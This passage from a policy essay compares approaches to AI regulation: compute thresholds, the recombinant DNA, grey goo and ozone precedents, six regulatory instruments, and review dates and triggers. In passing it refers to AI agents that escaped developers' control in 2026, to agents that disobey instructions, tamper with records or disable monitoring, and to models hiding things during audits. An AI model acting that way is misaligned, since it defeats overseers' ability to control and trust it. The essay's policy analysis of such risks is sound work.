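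*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, but such a model would fall far below both thresholds. Developers can also stay below them by building on an existing model or training a small model on a large one's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

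Even training computation has become harder to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later adjustments usually added about 1% more computation and other companies often repeated them. They wrote in May 2024, before developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The EU counts later adjustments too, but only those made before release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expresses doubt that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute can cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities unless lawyers interpret it very broadly. A Lawfare commentary raises a similar concern that the definitions of AI in many American bills may not fit the models of a few years from now.

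### A cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine, and to base any further requirements on the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

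The EU can also correct the filter's mistakes, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a protein-design model that the threshold alone would miss because it took only 10^24 FLOP to train.

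If leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, the thresholds would have identified the companies whose agents escaped in 2026. This is only weak evidence for the thresholds, because those companies were already well known. Thresholds are most useful for finding a developer that nobody is watching, but efficiency gains and inference compute make such a developer easier to miss.

The defence is much weaker when crossing the threshold means a ban. A filter that catches a harmless model only delays its developer with tests and paperwork, whereas a ban keeps anyone from using the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a set level of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also license or monitor training above 10^22 FLOP, which a single A100 could reach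 in about a year.

### Three earlier warnings

Scientists have warned about hypothetical dangers before, and governments have had to respond without knowing whether the warnings were right. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues wrote to *Science* asking biologists to postpone some experiments combining DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, though nobody had seen this happen.

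In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. In their summary statement, they proposed matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

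Researchers then tested the danger. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the 1970s and had exempted most experiments within a few years. It could do this on its own because Congress had considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. No epidemic followed, so the original fears were probably exaggerated. The rules delayed some research but didn't stop the field, and scientists were already using bacteria to make human insulin in 1978.

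There was much less evidence for the fear of "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described tiny machines that might copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them. The idea was in the newspapers by 2003, when the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), they reported no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future, or that mainstream scientists were trying to. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that factories wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves out of control, though somebody might build them on purpose.

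The British inquiry was more worried about nanoparticles, which companies were already making and which might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same material are not. It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. Such a rule was worth having whether or not grey goo was possible, whereas a licensing system for self-copying machines would have had no use because none existed. The episode is also weak evidence against the distraction claim, because alarm about grey goo probably helped prompt an inquiry that spent most of its effort on present materials.

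The warning about the ozone layer proved right. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any ozone loss at the time. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before Joseph Farman and colleagues reported a steep fall in ozone over Antarctica.

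Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first, the treaty required wealthy countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. But it also required governments to review the rules at least every four years, starting in 1990. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the gases by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for wealthy countries to 1996.

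The warnings differed in how much of each one people could check. That was a more useful guide to which warning to believe than the scientists' reputations, since Berg, Molina and Rowland all later won Nobel Prizes. Chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone, and instruments had already found CFCs in the air far from where anyone used them. Biologists could test their fears in a sealed laboratory. Nobody could test grey goo, because it required a machine that nobody knew how to build.

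Waiting for certainty about CFCs would also have let more of the gases build up, and they stay in the atmosphere for decades. Nothing comparable was building up while people argued about grey goo.

Parts of the AI scenario resemble each case. Researchers can test whether agents disobey instructions or tamper with records, much as biologists tested their bacteria. The claim that a superintelligence could overpower everyone is closer to grey goo, since it concerns a machine that doesn't exist. But the British inquiry found no serious effort to build self-copying machines, whereas several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Released model weights are a little like CFCs, because nobody can collect them again.

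### Whether legislators have to choose

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin, argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that regulators don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms. They argue that serious AI harms of either kind call for oversight at every stage, from design and training to deployment and any later adjustment. They add that once a law on present harms exists, amending it to deal with a new danger is easier than starting again. Fear of catastrophe, in turn, may win votes for regulation from people who don't usually care about discrimination or privacy.

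Red teaming is their best example. The same team can check whether a model produces abuse, how easily users can manipulate it and whether it reveals dangerous information. Liability for a self-driving car's accidents may similarly teach a company to test its other products more carefully.

Testing a model for racist answers and testing whether an agent would disable its monitoring software require many of the same things, including access to the model, trained staff and a legal right to publish the results. A government that has set these up for one test can run the other at a much lower cost. Its red teaming budget still has to cover both, because a tester who spends a week on one won't learn the result of the other.

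Tokson and colleagues are less convincing about open models. They consider it an advantage that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which is hard to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this a serious drawback, because they want powerful AI to be widely available for defence. Legislators often don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, but they still have to decide how widely available the technology should be.

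### Policies for every future

Narayanan and Kapoor provide a way to sort the policies. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They list three groups that they think pass this test:

- Protecting the institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
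- Building the ability to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency by developers and international cooperation.
- Preparing for specific harms, with early warning systems, better defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

A fourth group helps only if AI remains a tool people can control. It includes open releases, more competition between developers and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to contain, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but they think it would make AI more dangerous if it is an ordinary technology.

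Suppose a rule would bring society a net benefit of G if AI becomes hard to control and a net loss of L if it doesn't. The rule is worth having if the probability p that AI becomes hard to control is greater than L / (L + G). If L is $20 billion and G is $180 billion, p has to be above 10%, so people whose estimates of p fall on different sides of 10% will disagree about the rule. If the rule has a net benefit in both cases, it is worth having whatever p is, and they can agree on it.

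But a policy can help in every future and still not help enough. Hospitals that keep paper records will cope better with any cyberattack, but those records would not protect them from a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project could therefore support everything in the first three groups and still think the list leaves out the most important rules.

### Six instruments compared

The table compares six common proposals in two possible futures. The last column is a judgment about the main camps in this debate, and some people in each camp would disagree with it.

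| Instrument | If AI stays controllable | If AI becomes hard to control | Where the camps stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps others fix the same fault | Gives early warning, if small failures come first | Broad agreement |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes fraud, bias and poor security | Exposes dangers that a company is hiding | Broad agreement |
| Independent audits | Find faults that customers can't see | May miss what a model hides during tests | Agree on testing, disagree on what follows a failure |
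| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters little if the loss exceeds what a firm can pay | Agree on keeping it, disagree on whether it is enough |
| Licensing | Raises costs and favours large firms | Lets a government stop a reckless developer | Real trade-off |
| Limits on open model weights | Deprive researchers and defenders of tools | Prevent a release that nobody can reverse | Real trade-off |

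Incident reporting and whistleblower protections have unusually wide support. Narayanan and Kapoor want both, Amodei supports incident reporting, and Anthropic's draft bill includes both, according to Baker Botts. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that both might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. He may be too hopeful, since he hosts a podcast that takes extreme risks very seriously, but these measures are weaker than the ones he would most like.

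These two measures also improve the evidence for every other decision. Reports from ordinary use, for example, would help show whether careless testing explains most of the escapes of 2026. If it doesn't, people who now oppose licensing would have a reason to reconsider.

People who support audits often disagree about what they are for. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of the kinds it lists within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes for another contract might still go easy on a client. Zvi, who wants much stricter rules, supports audits but worries that a company determined to game a risk report could do so fairly easily.

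Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep liability. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and would also add regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules based on predicting risks, but they note that courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Neither problem justifies exempting AI companies from the law that applies to everyone else.

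Licensing divides people because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's draft mostly leaves that burden with the government. A company could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to stop it, and no other agency could suspend it. This restricts developers much less than a licence would, so it would do less harm if AI stays controllable. But it would also give less protection if AI becomes uncontrollable, because the government would have to recognize the danger and win in court before anything went wrong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

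The hardest trade-off is over open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course works well for competition policy, since a government that breaks up a company can later allow a merger, but it works badly for a published model because nobody can recall the copies. A permanent ban would have its own drawbacks for defenders, so a temporary hold that gives them time to prepare is easier to justify than either a ban or immediate release.

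### Review dates and triggers

Legislators who distrust a forecast can write laws that allow for it being wrong. A law can have a review date, when an agency must reconsider it, or an expiry date, when it lapses unless the legislature renews it. It can also have a trigger, an event that automatically tightens or relaxes its requirements.

Expiry dates don't guarantee that evidence will decide a law's future. Congress set its 1994 assault weapons ban to expire after ten years and let it lapse in 2004. It also put expiry dates on many surveillance powers it granted after the September 11 attacks, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Politics probably had more to do with both outcomes than any finding about whether the laws worked. An expiry date is especially risky when a legislature is deadlocked, because a useful rule can lapse even if most members want to keep it.

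Whether a rule should expire by default depends on what it does. A restriction on building or releasing models should probably lapse unless somebody can show that it is still needed, since it does harm if the danger was imaginary. Incident reporting should continue unless legislators repeal it, because if it lapsed after a few years with few incidents, nobody would be collecting the reports that could show whether incidents had become more common.

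A trigger is more reliable when combined with a final date. The Commission's original proposal for delaying Europe's high-risk rules had both. According to BDO Malta's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026), once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, the rules would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI built into products. If the support never arrived, the rules would still have started on the final dates. Lawmakers kept only those dates. The combination was sensible because the trigger allowed an early start and the final dates prevented officials from delaying the rules forever by not finishing the standards.

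Amodei wants triggers for the opposite purpose, to tighten rules as models improve. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and regulators could block a model that crossed one if its safety hadn't improved to match. The agency could also extend his proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period. Unlike compute thresholds, capability thresholds cover a dangerous model however little computing power its training took. But Amodei proposes no specific values, and abilities are harder to measure than computing power.

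Legislators could combine the two by using training compute to decide which developers must submit to tests, and the test results to decide what else the law requires. They could set the compute threshold relative to the largest known training run, so that it keeps tracking the frontier. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, it would be 10^26 FLOP when leading models used 10^27, and it would rise without a new vote. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that a rule of this kind gradually stops covering any given level of ability, which makes sense only if older models become less dangerous as newer ones arrive. That may be true of loss of control, if newer systems can restrain older ones, but it is less likely to be true of help with biological weapons, so a separate test for that danger should stay fixed as the frontier advances.
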